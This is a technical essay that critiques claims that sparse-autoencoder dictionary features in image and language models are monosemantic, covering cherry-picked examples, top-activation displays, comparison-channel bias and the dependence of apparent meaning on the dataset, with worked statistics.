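# Selection and presentation effects behind claims that dictionary features are monosemantic

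## What dictionary features are and what it means to call them monosemantic

Dictionary learning describes the activity inside a neural network by rewriting the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input as a sum of a few items from a much larger set, the dictionary. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activity of the first. Each dictionary item has its own hidden unit in the SAE, which is active for some inputs and zero for the rest. The unit and its item together form a feature. Researchers often call these features monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one describable kind of input, such as curves at a certain angle or text in Arabic script. A unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is polysemantic.

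If features are monosemantic, a reader can learn from a list of the active ones what the network has detected in an image. But the list is misleading if the features only look monosemantic because of the examples researchers chose to print.

### A convolutional layer as a grid of vectors

A convolutional network runs the same detectors at every position of an image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the output of one layer as a cube of numbers, in which two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the detector, or channel. Fixing the channel gives a map of where that detector fires, while fixing the position gives a vector with one entry per channel. For instance, a layer with a 14-by-14 grid and 512 channels turns one photograph into 196 vectors of 512 numbers. An SAE usually trains on a sample of these vectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*,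 Gorton (2024) drew ten positions per image, favouring those with large activations.

Each channel is one coordinate axis of the space containing these vectors, and nothing in ordinary training forces an axis to have a single meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization, which adjusts an image until a unit responds strongly, produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. This is evidence against the unit responding to some property they all share, such as a pair of round shiny things side by side.

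Their explanation is superposition, in which a layer spreads one property over many channels and so fits in more properties than it has channels. They found an example in the same network, where one middle layer has a clean car detector that responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several channels that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs seldom occur together. A layer can fit in the extra properties because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

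Mixed units may also have causes other than crowding. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a network may encode its concepts along directions that do not line up with the channels. Their example is a channel in ResNet-50, another image classifier, that fires for both digital clocks and cauliflower. They compared which channels of the preceding layer drive it in each case and found a cosine similarity of only 0.47, where 1 would mean identical drivers. According to work reviewed in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise and sparsity penalties during training can also produce mixed units by accident.

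A polysemantic unit can even give a lower loss than a monosemantic one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) works through a toy network with a single on/off unit and four equally common inputs, each with its own correct answer. The network is scored by cross-entropy loss, which image classifiers also commonly use. If the unit fires for only one input, the network gets that input right and guesses among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two inputs, the network always guesses between two answers, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Superposition plays no part in this result because the network has only one unit.

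### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues define their SAE with three equations, for an activation vector **x** with *n* entries:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d = \mathbf{b}_d+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

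The top line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset **b**_d from the vector, multiplies the result by the weight matrix *W*_e, which has one row per feature, and adds a bias **b**_e that works as a threshold for each feature. The ReLU function then replaces negative numbers with zero, giving **f**, a list of *m* feature activations, where *m* is usually several times larger than *n*.

The middle line is the decoder, which builds an approximation **x̂** of the original vector. The columns of the matrix *W*_d are the dictionary. Column *i* is the direction **d**_i that feature *i* adds to the sum, scaled by its activation *f*_i.

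The last line is the loss that training minimizes over the set *X* of training vectors. It adds the squared distance between each vector and its reconstruction to a penalty on the total feature activation. The coefficient λ scales the penalty, so a higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Every **d**_i has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the directions. Some later versions drop the penalty. For example, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) keeps the 32 largest feature activations at each position and sets the others to zero.

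No term in this loss measures meaning. Training favors accurate reconstruction from few active features, and researchers hope that if a network stores many rare properties as directions, this training will recover them. Whether it does must be tested with evidence other than the loss.

Unlike features, channels are therefore part of the network itself. The network computes them and uses them in the next layer, and their number is part of its design. The SAE computes the features, researchers choose how many there are, and the reconstruction is never exact. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction removed 21% of the layer's contribution to prediction. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss of fidelity as the main drawback of SAEs and instead splits the units of vision models into subunits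 that add up exactly to the original. Features also tend to span several of the network's own units. The language-model feature for Arabic script, for example, has sizeable coefficients on 27 of the layer's 512 neurons, and the three largest are negative. An SAE for a convolutional layer runs at every position, so a feature, like a channel, yields a map over the image.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, stress that a feature's encoder weights control when it fires, while its decoder direction is what it adds. In one language-model SAE, they found a feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two were active together at only 7 places, yet their decoder directions were similar, and adding either one had nearly the same effect on the model's output. Claims of monosemanticity are mostly about when a feature fires, so both features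 would count as monosemantic.

### Specificity, sensitivity and density

Suppose that researchers think a feature represents car fronts, and that they label a million image positions to check. The counts below are invented.

| | Car front present | No car front | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 1,200 | 997,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

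Specificity is the share of the feature's activations that fall on car fronts: 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Sensitivity is the share of car fronts on which the feature is active: 800 of 2,000, or 40%. Density is the share of all positions on which it is active: 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. (Medical statistics uses "specificity" for something else, the share of negatives that a test leaves alone. Here that would be 99.98%, and almost any rarely active feature would score as well.)

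Specificity bears most directly on monosemanticity because the typical polysemantic unit fires for plainly unrelated things, so Bricken and colleagues gave it priority. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their training text but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active.

How to interpret a figure like 80% depends on what the 200 stray positions in the table show. If they all show cat faces, the feature is polysemantic, but if they show the fronts of buses, the label was too narrow. They might also be faint activations with nothing in common. Researchers also choose the label, and a wider one can raise specificity while lowering sensitivity. If they call the feature a vehicle detector, the buses count as correct activations, but every truck it misses counts against it. Olah and colleagues accept that one kind of input can vary in appearance,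 so a dog-head detector that fires for heads turned left and heads turned right is not polysemantic in their sense. Researchers have to judge how far to widen the label, because no formula in this literature settles it.

A feature whose examples look perfect can still have poor sensitivity, failing to activate on many similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters called 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real activating texts, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. Such a feature may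 be monosemantic, but it would be wrong to call it "the watermelon feature" if it fails to activate on most texts about watermelons.

A feature's density depends on whether one counts positions or images. A feature that is active at 5 of 196 positions in one of every ten images has a density of about 0.26% over positions and 10% over images, so a density figure for a convolutional network means little without its unit.

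### Four claims under one name

"SAE features are monosemantic" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest reading of the claim is that some features are monosemantic. A few thoroughly examined cases are enough to support it, and researchers may choose which ones. Bricken and colleagues picked features for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) because simple rules can label such text automatically, and they told readers they had cherry-picked them. Gorton's curve detectors support the same kind of claim for a convolutional network. This reading requires examining each chosen feature in depth, above all checking its specificity at weak activations as well as strong ones.

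The claim that the typical feature is monosemantic is much bigger, and no number of hand-picked examples can support it. It requires a random sample from a stated population and a definition of "typical". Zhang and Wang observe that monosemanticity is a property of single features, so any verdict on a dictionary needs a rule for combining them. The usual rule weights all features equally. They instead sorted language-model features by their average share of the total activation and tested how well a written explanation let another model rank three texts by activation. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap is small on average but reaches five or six points in two SAE designs that fix the number of active features. Weighting all features equally therefore makes a dictionary look slightly better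 than it would if the dominant features counted for more.

The third claim is comparative: features are more monosemantic than channels, or than neurons in a language model. Testing it requires sampling and scoring both kinds of unit in the same way. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, using a score from 0 to 1 for how distinct a unit's activations are across topics. On encyclopedia texts in 14 classes, the neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.405 and two SAEs scored 0.621 and 0.680. A strength of the score is that it uses whole distributions of activation. However, any unit whose activations all fall in one class scores a perfect 1, and this can include a feature that fires on only one text, so part of the gap may come from sparsity alone. Features can also score higher than neurons without being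 pure. In a test on four word classes, about 18% of the most active units in the smaller SAE were common to all four classes, compared with about 38% for neurons.

The last claim is that features reflect what the network learned. This can be false even if every feature is perfectly specific. Sky and grass already differ in a photograph, and some of that difference remains after the photograph passes through a network with arbitrary weights, so a clean sky feature could come entirely from the photographs. One way to test the claim is to compare the results with those from a network that has learned nothing. Another is to measure how features affect the output, which Bricken and colleagues did alongside a check with shuffled weights. They did not train their SAE on the language model's predictions, so the SAE's objective cannot explain why removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at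 predicting Arabic text.

### Three choices, and a missing comparison

Three choices can make a dictionary look more monosemantic than it is, and none of them requires bad faith.

Researchers choose which features to show. If only 5% of a dictionary's 4,096 features were monosemantic, that would still leave about 205, more than enough to fill a paper's figures. Such examples show that some features are monosemantic, but they provide almost no evidence about the typical feature.

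Researchers choose which inputs to show for each feature. If a unit responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars, its twenty strongest examples may all be cats. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples, and they sampled from the full range of activation for their own scoring.

Researchers also choose which features to count. Bricken and colleagues left out 168 features that never fired and 292 that fired on less than one example in a million, together 11% of the dictionary. If 3,000 of the remaining 3,636 were interpretable, the rate would be 83% of the features counted but 73% of the features trained. Leaving out features that never fire is easy to defend, since they have no inputs to interpret. But the very rare features do fire, and the researchers could make sense of almost none of them. Tian and colleagues also had good reasons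 to filter, because a sensitivity test needs enough examples, but only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled passed the filter, so their percentages describe about a fifth of the sample.

Better sampling and fuller reporting can correct all three, but they can't make up for the lack of a control. A team could sample features at random, show inputs from every level of activation, leave nothing out, and report that 70% of features are monosemantic. Readers still couldn't tell how much of that result was due to the network's training, because the same procedure might give 60% on a network with random weights, or on a dictionary with random directions. The comparison with channels isn't a substitute for this control, because it compares a sparse description of the activations with a dense one from the same trained network. A sparse description of an untrained network might beat that network's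 channels too.

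## Handpicked features and what they can prove

Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1 and introduced each dictionary with a single feature. The dictionaries have two to eight features for each channel, or roughly 2,900 features in total. Gorton printed each of the five chosen features beside photographs from different levels of activation, a feature visualization, and the channel most similar to it.

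Gorton offers these five as examples and suspects that they reflect a general trend, but writes that "we don't aim to defend this in a systematic way at this stage." Gorton defends only existence claims, namely that some interpretable features are not visible in the channels, that some new curve detectors fill gaps between the known ones, and that some polysemantic channels split into cleaner features.

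### One good case

Handpicking is a sound way to support an existence claim, because one good case is enough. Bricken and colleagues call their close study of a few language-model features an existence proof, and they argue separately, from other evidence, that the typical feature is interpretable. Choosing a few features also left them time to test each one in several ways. For example, they trained a second language model from a different random starting point and looked for a counterpart to their Arabic feature. They found one whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's over about 41 million tokens. Handpicking the original feature would be unlikely to produce that match on its own.

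A handpicked feature must also hold up on evidence that wasn't used to pick it. Suppose that all 768 features in a dictionary are badly mixed, and only half of the photographs that activate each one show its main subject. A researcher looks at ten random photographs per feature. The chance that all ten match is 1 in 1,024 for any one feature, but across 768 features there is a 53% chance that at least one looks perfect, and about eight will have nine or more matches. If the researcher prints only those eight, readers will wrongly conclude that they are nearly pure. Ten new photographs for each would expose the mistake, because on average only about five would match.

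Gorton's curve detectors pass a check of this kind. Earlier researchers had studied InceptionV1's curve channels using computer-drawn curves with a range of orientations and radii, and Gorton tested the new features on the same curves. The experimenter sets each curve's orientation, so the test doesn't depend on anyone picking photographs or guessing afterwards what they have in common. Some features closely matched the known curve channels. Others responded most strongly at orientations that no known curve channel covered.

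This is the best-supported result in the paper. Gorton compared the new features with the known family of curve channels, which is a fair comparison, and one feature that peaks in a gap is enough to establish the claim.

The test uses only curves as stimuli, so it measures how narrowly a feature is tuned among curves but not whether it also fires for fur or lettering. Gorton also plots responses in standard deviations of each unit's activation, which makes the peaks of rarely active units look taller. A unit that is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a peak of about 32 standard deviations, while a unit that is 1 on one input in ten has a peak of about 3. This scaling changes the height of the peaks but not the orientations at which they occur, so it doesn't affect the claim about gaps.

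Curve detectors are also a favourable example. InceptionV1 splits its later layers into branches, groups of channels that use filters of different sizes, and Gorton had trained the SAE for the fifth layer on the 5×5 branch alone. When Gorton later trained one on the whole layer, the share of each feature's weight on that branch ranged from almost none to about 80%, and the features with the highest shares tended to be curve detectors. An SAE trained only on the 5×5 branch is therefore better suited to finding curve detectors than most of the layer's other features.

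### Two readings of the same curves

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, returned to these curves with a different kind of dictionary. They agree that SAE features fill most of the gaps, but they treat orientation as one continuous property, which the layer represents as a closed loop in activation space. They argue that an SAE has to cut the loop into slices because each of its features is a single direction. Their method groups directions into blocks, and one block of 16 directions stayed active at every orientation.

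The new features still exist on this reading, and each still responds to a narrow range of orientations. But the reading casts doubt on the idea that InceptionV1 has a fixed set of curve detectors, some of which researchers had overlooked. If orientation is continuous, the number of detectors depends on how finely the dictionary divides it, and a larger dictionary might find more.

The same work complicates Gorton's claim about splitting. That claim rests mainly on one channel, which earlier researchers had found to respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's SAE represents the channel mostly with three features. Two respond to one curve each, and the third still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell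 and those of the single-curve features grew. A higher penalty normally shrinks activations, so that effect doesn't explain the growth.

Still, this evidence comes from one channel, chosen as a striking example, and three settings of a penalty that researchers choose themselves. Fel and colleagues offer another account of channels like it. They varied a curve's orientation through a full circle and decomposed their block's response. The largest component, with 59% of the variance, repeats once per turn, and the next, with 18%, repeats every half turn. A channel that depends on the second component would respond both to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees, and they propose that some of InceptionV1's curve channels do this. If Gorton's channel is one of them, it has a single describable property, orientation regardless of direction, and the SAE has split something that was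 already simple. Gorton's evidence shows that an SAE can split the channel into separate curves, but it is weaker evidence that the channel was mixing unrelated things.

The other existence claim, that the SAE finds interpretable features not visible in the channels, is harder to assess because it depends on judging images by eye. One of the five features responds to brightness gradients. Earlier attempts had failed to classify the channel that contributes most to it, and the SAE splits that channel into features for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrasts, and striped textures. Another feature detects boundaries in general, while its closest channel responds most to boundaries with fur on one side. The photographs seem to support Gorton's hedged descriptions ("relatively" monosemantic). But InceptionV1 already has clean channels, so one more clean unit would prove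 little about SAEs. The more interesting claim is that no channel does the same job, and showing that requires a proper search of the channels. Gorton appears to have matched features to channels by weight. Bricken and colleagues tried that method on their language model and found that, in rare cases, it missed a similar neuron that they found by comparing activations.

### Five clean features out of 768

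None of this shows what the rest of the dictionary looks like. The 5×5 branch has 96 channels, and its dictionary has eight times as many features, or 768. If only 5% of them meet some standard of purity fixed in advance, a researcher still has about 38 clean features to choose from. Five features drawn at random would all be clean with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

A figure is evidence about the typical feature only if a different typical feature would probably have produced a different figure. A researcher looking for five clean features will find them whether 5% or 95% of the dictionary is clean, so a handpicked figure can hardly distinguish the two cases. If five features were drawn at random, all five would be clean 77% of the time in the 95% clean dictionary and almost never in the 5% clean one. Gorton took one feature from each of five dictionaries, so each dictionary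 needed only one clean feature.

Five random draws would rule out a terrible dictionary but not a mediocre one. If a share *q* of features is unclean, then *n* random draws all come out clean with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this probability 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five draws the bound is 45%, so nearly half the dictionary could still be unclean. For 60 draws it is 4.9%. A sample with failures is useful too. If 50 of the 60 are clean, the clean share of the dictionary is probably between 72% and 91%. These figures hardly depend on the size of the dictionary, so a sample of 60 is about as informative for a million features as for 768. Labeling 60 features is manageable work for a team that has already trained the SAE, and I can think of no technical reason to leave the sample out.

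### How later studies chose their figures

Later SAE studies of convolutional networks have mostly relied on chosen examples. Bozoukov, who worked on the middle layers of InceptionV1, illustrates features for animals in particular poses, parts of animals and breeds of dog. Bozoukov offers no full catalogue but holds that the examples are enough to show a general trend of each branch specializing in certain subjects. This claim goes further than Gorton's, though the evidence is similar. Bozoukov also plots, for many features at once, how much of each feature's weight falls on a given branch. These plots are better evidence that features concentrate on branches than that the features in a branch share a subject, because the evidence about subjects still comes from the chosen examples.

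The selection is easiest to follow in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to recognize 70 families of aircraft, then trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the network's last stage. Sharma averaged each feature's activation over the 50 image patches that activated it most, and kept the 100 features with the highest averages. The paper illustrates 16 of these and tests eight, or one in every 1,024 of the SAE's features. Sharma picked the eight because they were visually interpretable and covered a range of aircraft parts.

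Sharma describes none of these eight features as perfectly monosemantic and warns that they may not be representative of the dictionary. One fires mostly on the fairings under the wing that cover the flap mechanism, but also on other parts of the fuselage. Another fires mostly on the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s and sometimes around the engines. Because Sharma was looking for interpretable features, the selection should have made the dictionary look cleaner than it is, so a mixed result is more informative than a clean one would have been. But it can't be used to estimate a rate for all 8,192 features, because Sharma first narrowed them by activation strength, and strongly active features may be unusual in other ways.

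There is some evidence, from channels rather than SAE features, that handpicking matters less than the arithmetic suggests. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. With photographs as the reference images, people were right 92% of the time. They did slightly better on channels researchers had singled out as interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not significant, and Borowski and colleagues concluded that the choice of channels was a minor issue.

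I would not use that result as evidence of monosemanticity. Only ten people took part in the experiment, and scores near 92% leave little room for handpicked channels to do better. The two new images came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which makes the task about as easy as it can be. More importantly, a polysemantic channel can also pass this test. If its reference images show both cats and cars, a person will correctly choose a new picture of a cat.

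### Choosing the comparison channel

A figure that pairs a feature with a channel involves a second choice, and Gorton's layout shows why it matters. The feature is included because it looked clean, but the channel is included because it resembles the feature, whether or not it looks clean. Suppose that 30% of features and 30% of channels are clean, so the SAE has achieved nothing, and that a channel's resemblance to a feature has no bearing on whether it is clean. All five features in a figure would be clean, but on average only one or two of their matching channels would be, so the figure would show a large improvement that doesn't exist.

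Drawing the features at random removes most of this bias, but mixed channels are still overrepresented because they are matched to more features. Suppose 48 of the 96 channels are clean and each is the closest match for one feature, while each of the 48 mixed channels is the closest match for 15. Mixed channels would then be the closest match for 720 of the 768 features, so a random feature would have a mixed partner 94% of the time, even though only half of the channels are mixed.

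Running the comparison in both directions would fix this. A team could draw 50 channels at random and find the most similar feature for each, then draw 50 features at random and find the most similar channel for each. Raters would score all the units without knowing which were features. The advantage doesn't depend on the starting point if features score as cleaner in both halves, but the matching probably produced the difference if they do so only when the draw starts from features. Gorton's double-curve example does start from a channel, but one already known to respond to two things. A random channel might already have been clean, in which case raters would need to check whether the SAE had kept it whole or broken it into fragments.

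Comparing a feature with the most similar neuron is the right way to test whether the feature is just that neuron under another name. Bricken and colleagues did this for their Arabic feature and found that the neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one example. This shows that the feature is not a neuron, but it was not meant to show that features in general are more monosemantic than neurons.

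Tests of what a feature does to the output also need a fair comparison. When Sharma set a chosen feature to zero across the whole image, the network's score for the correct aircraft fell by 0.098 on average, against 0.000 for a random feature. But a random feature may be inactive on that image, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing. A feature drawn from those active on the same image would be a harder and more useful comparison. The effect was small in any case, and no prediction changed.

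### Random samples, quantiles and browsers

A random sample is the simplest remedy, and the only one here that directly estimates what fraction of features are monosemantic. It is also easy to make credible, because the features in an ordinary SAE are numbered arbitrarily. A team can announce in advance that it will print the first 20 active features, and readers can check that it did.

Small random samples can still mislead by luck. If a fifth of a dictionary's features are unclean, about a third of random five-feature figures will contain none of them. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They scored every unit by how alike its top images are, then showed five channels and five directions from five evenly spaced quantiles of the score, so that weak units had to appear alongside strong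 ones. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on small images in ten classes.

Klindt and colleagues also compared the full score distributions of 256 directions and 256 channels, and the directions scored higher. They then split the channels at the median score and looked for new directions within each half. The new directions beat the channels in both halves, so the gain was not limited to low-scoring channels. Among these studies, this comes closest to a test that starts from the channels. However, the directions came from clustering the activations, and an SAE they also tried scored lower, so the result supports looking beyond channels more than it supports SAEs.

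A quantile display is only as informative as the score used to rank the features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of interpretability on SAEs for vision transformers. One was how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a written explanation. The established measures correlated neither with this one nor with each other. If the same holds for convolutional networks, a feature in the bottom tenth on one measure could easily rank near the top on another, and a team that tried several scores could pick the one with the most flattering display. A quantile figure is good for showing the range of a dictionary, but a random sample should accompany it.

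Public browsers let readers, rather than researchers, choose which features to examine. Bricken and colleagues published examples for every feature in 90 dictionaries, so anyone who doubts their selection can draw another sample. They also published a view of 25 texts that shows all the features active on each token. An image version could take random photographs and list every active feature at each position, which would show readers the features they would meet when using the dictionary. Bozoukov calls for displays of all features at once as a next step for InceptionV1. Measuring the features still requires someone to draw a sample and score it, and visitors who browse thousands of features will remember the striking ones.

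Readers can over-interpret features even when the sample is truly random. *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features* (CallumMcDougall, 2024), posted on April 1, parodies this with joke features, so it is not evidence about real SAEs. One supposed feature fires on strings of DNA, and after twice widening the surrounding text, the interpreter concludes that it detects the DNA of Japanese brown rats. Another activates at a few fixed levels, which the interpreter decodes as Morse code. In both cases the interpreter keeps changing the display until a pattern appears.

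Bricken and colleagues report that some features made no sense to them at first but became understandable on deeper inspection. That may well be right, since some features are subtle, but someone inventing a pattern would have the same experience. To tell the two apart, researchers can write down their final label and then use it to predict the feature's activity on inputs they have not seen.

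## Why the strongest activations can make a mixed feature look pure

Predicting a feature's activity on unseen inputs properly tests a label only if some of those inputs activate the feature weakly and others strongly. The usual display shows only the few images, often nine, on which a feature is most active, and the reader works out what they have in common. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for instance, describes one SAE feature of a vision model by the white throats and black eyes in its top images. A concept that keeps appearing among the top images must be strongly associated with the feature, but it may still account for only a small share of the images on which the feature is active.

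### Nine dog heads out of a thousand images

Suppose that a feature is active on 1,000 images. A hundred of them show dog heads, with activations around 8, and the other 900 show unrelated things, with activations around 2. In each group the activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. (A few of the 900 would then fall below zero, which can't happen with a real feature, but this makes no difference at the top of the range.)

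The ninth-strongest dog head will have an activation of about 9.3, while the strongest of the 900 unrelated images will reach only about 5.2. The chance of any unrelated image reaching the top nine is less than one in a billion. The figure will therefore show nine dog heads, although the feature's specificity for dog heads is only 10%. Printing more images hardly helps, because on average the top 100 would include fewer than one unrelated image. Nine images drawn at random from the 1,000 would include about one dog head, and would include none 39% of the time.

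The odds that an image with activation *a* shows a dog head are

$$\frac{100}{900}\,e^{6a-30}$$

At an activation of 5, the odds are 1 to 9, the same as for all 1,000 images. Each further unit of activation multiplies the odds by *e*⁶, or about 400, so at an activation of 6 they are 45 to 1.

The gap between the groups doesn't need to be this wide. If the dog heads had activations around 4 instead of 8, the top nine would still include only about one stray image in every three such figures, on average. The mixture would also be harder to detect. A histogram of the original feature's activations would have separate peaks at 2 and 8, which would warn a careful researcher. The second feature's histogram would have only one peak, because two normal distributions with the same spread merge into a single peak when their means are no more than two standard deviations apart.

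A larger dataset makes the display less representative. ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, has about 1.28 million training photographs. If a feature is active on 1% of them, a display of nine images covers 0.07% of its activations. With ten times as many photographs, it would cover 0.007%, and the nine images would come from further out in the tail.

The dog-head feature could still be useful as a detector, with a specificity of about 99% if you ignore activations below 5. How much the weaker activations matter depends on what the network does with them. But nine top-activating images aren't enough to support a claim about everything the feature responds to.

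### Butterfly and bus detectors

Real units can be more extreme than this example. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) studied AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional classifier, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same kind of object. One AlexNet unit easily meets this criterion, since 59 of its top 60 images show Monarch butterflies.

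Gale and colleagues object that the 59 Monarchs among the unit's top 60 images are only 5% of the 1,241 in the data, but 60 images couldn't include more than 5% even if the unit were perfect. Their other counts are stronger evidence against the unit's selectivity. It was active on roughly 120,000 images, of which only 1,169 were Monarchs. Monarchs therefore make up 98% of the top 60 images but about 1% of all the images that activate the unit. A second unit had a similarly clean top 60, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. No unit they tested in the hidden layers did better on that measure.

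Gale and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each unit, the one that maximizes sensitivity minus the share of other images above the threshold. The first butterfly unit scored 0.82 out of 1, but about 99% of the images above its threshold showed something other than a Monarch. They call this 99% a false-alarm rate, though the term usually means the share of non-Monarchs above the threshold, which a score of 0.82 limits to at most 18%. Both figures are possible because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images, so even a modest share of the other images outnumbers them many times over.

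These results show that "Monarch detector" is the wrong label, but they don't establish that the unit is polysemantic. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to an unknown property that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If that property were a pattern of orange and black, for example, the label would only be too narrow. The unit is in a fully connected layer, which has no map over image positions, so it isn't a channel.

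Gale and colleagues tested channels in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Network Dissection, an automatic method, had labeled 25 channels in one layer as bus detectors because the regions where they were strongly active overlapped with buses that people had outlined in photographs. Gale and colleagues ran 100,000 ImageNet images through the network, including 300 of buses. In the best of the 25 channels, 58 of the top 100 images showed buses. In eight channels, none of the top 100 did, and one of these eight had the highest overlap score of all. Yet the method's website showed four example pictures for each channel, and for 18 of the 25 channels, at least one of the four contained a bus.

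Here a longer list of top images was enough to expose the problem, because other subjects activated the channels as strongly as buses did. In the dog-head example, the unrelated images all produce weak activations, so the list would have to run well past 100 images to include them. The best bus channel also had weak activations on unrelated images. It was active on every bus image and on 83% of the others, so buses made up about 0.4% of the images that activated it, barely more than their 0.3% share of the dataset.

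*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a tool for describing units automatically, makes a similar comparison for units in two other convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Even for the most interpretable units, the descriptions fit images from the top 0.1% of activations well but were often only slightly related to images from the top 1% and top 5%. Descriptions of colors and other simple properties fit images from these wider ranges better than descriptions of objects did.

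Part of this drift is unavoidable. If a dataset has 1,000 equally common classes, each makes up 0.1% of the images, so at least 90% of the images in any unit's top 1% must come from outside a given class. A polysemantic channel would still be active on those images, whereas a perfect detector for the class would be inactive. Readers can't distinguish the two from whole-dataset percentiles unless the display also shows the activations.

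### A meaning that changes with the dataset

The top images also depend on which images were available. If every photograph in a dataset shows an aircraft, every feature's top images will show aircraft, whatever else the feature might respond to.

In the best demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. The team recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer gives for each sentence as a whole, treating each number as the activation of one neuron. For each neuron in a random set, they then found the ten sentences in each collection with the highest activations.

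In the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found what seemed to be a clear meaning and had no reason to doubt it.

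To measure how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or chosen at random. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten. Both annotators found one for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random selections, so top sentences have more in common than chance would explain. But the patterns often changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. The annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore not evidence that BERT uses that neuron for anything in particular.

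Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and the four collections occupy different regions. The far end of almost any direction will therefore land in some cluster of similar sentences, and which cluster depends on the collection. Unusual sentences make this worse. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, but the effect remained after these sentences were removed. Annotators also contributed, since some reported patterns much more readily than others.

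The percentages may not apply to SAE features in a convolutional network. BERT's neurons take positive and negative values and respond to every sentence to some degree, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most inputs. But similar photographs also tend to produce similar activation vectors, so the same mechanism could operate in these networks. Repeating the display with a different set of photographs would be an easy way to check.

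### A test with human participants

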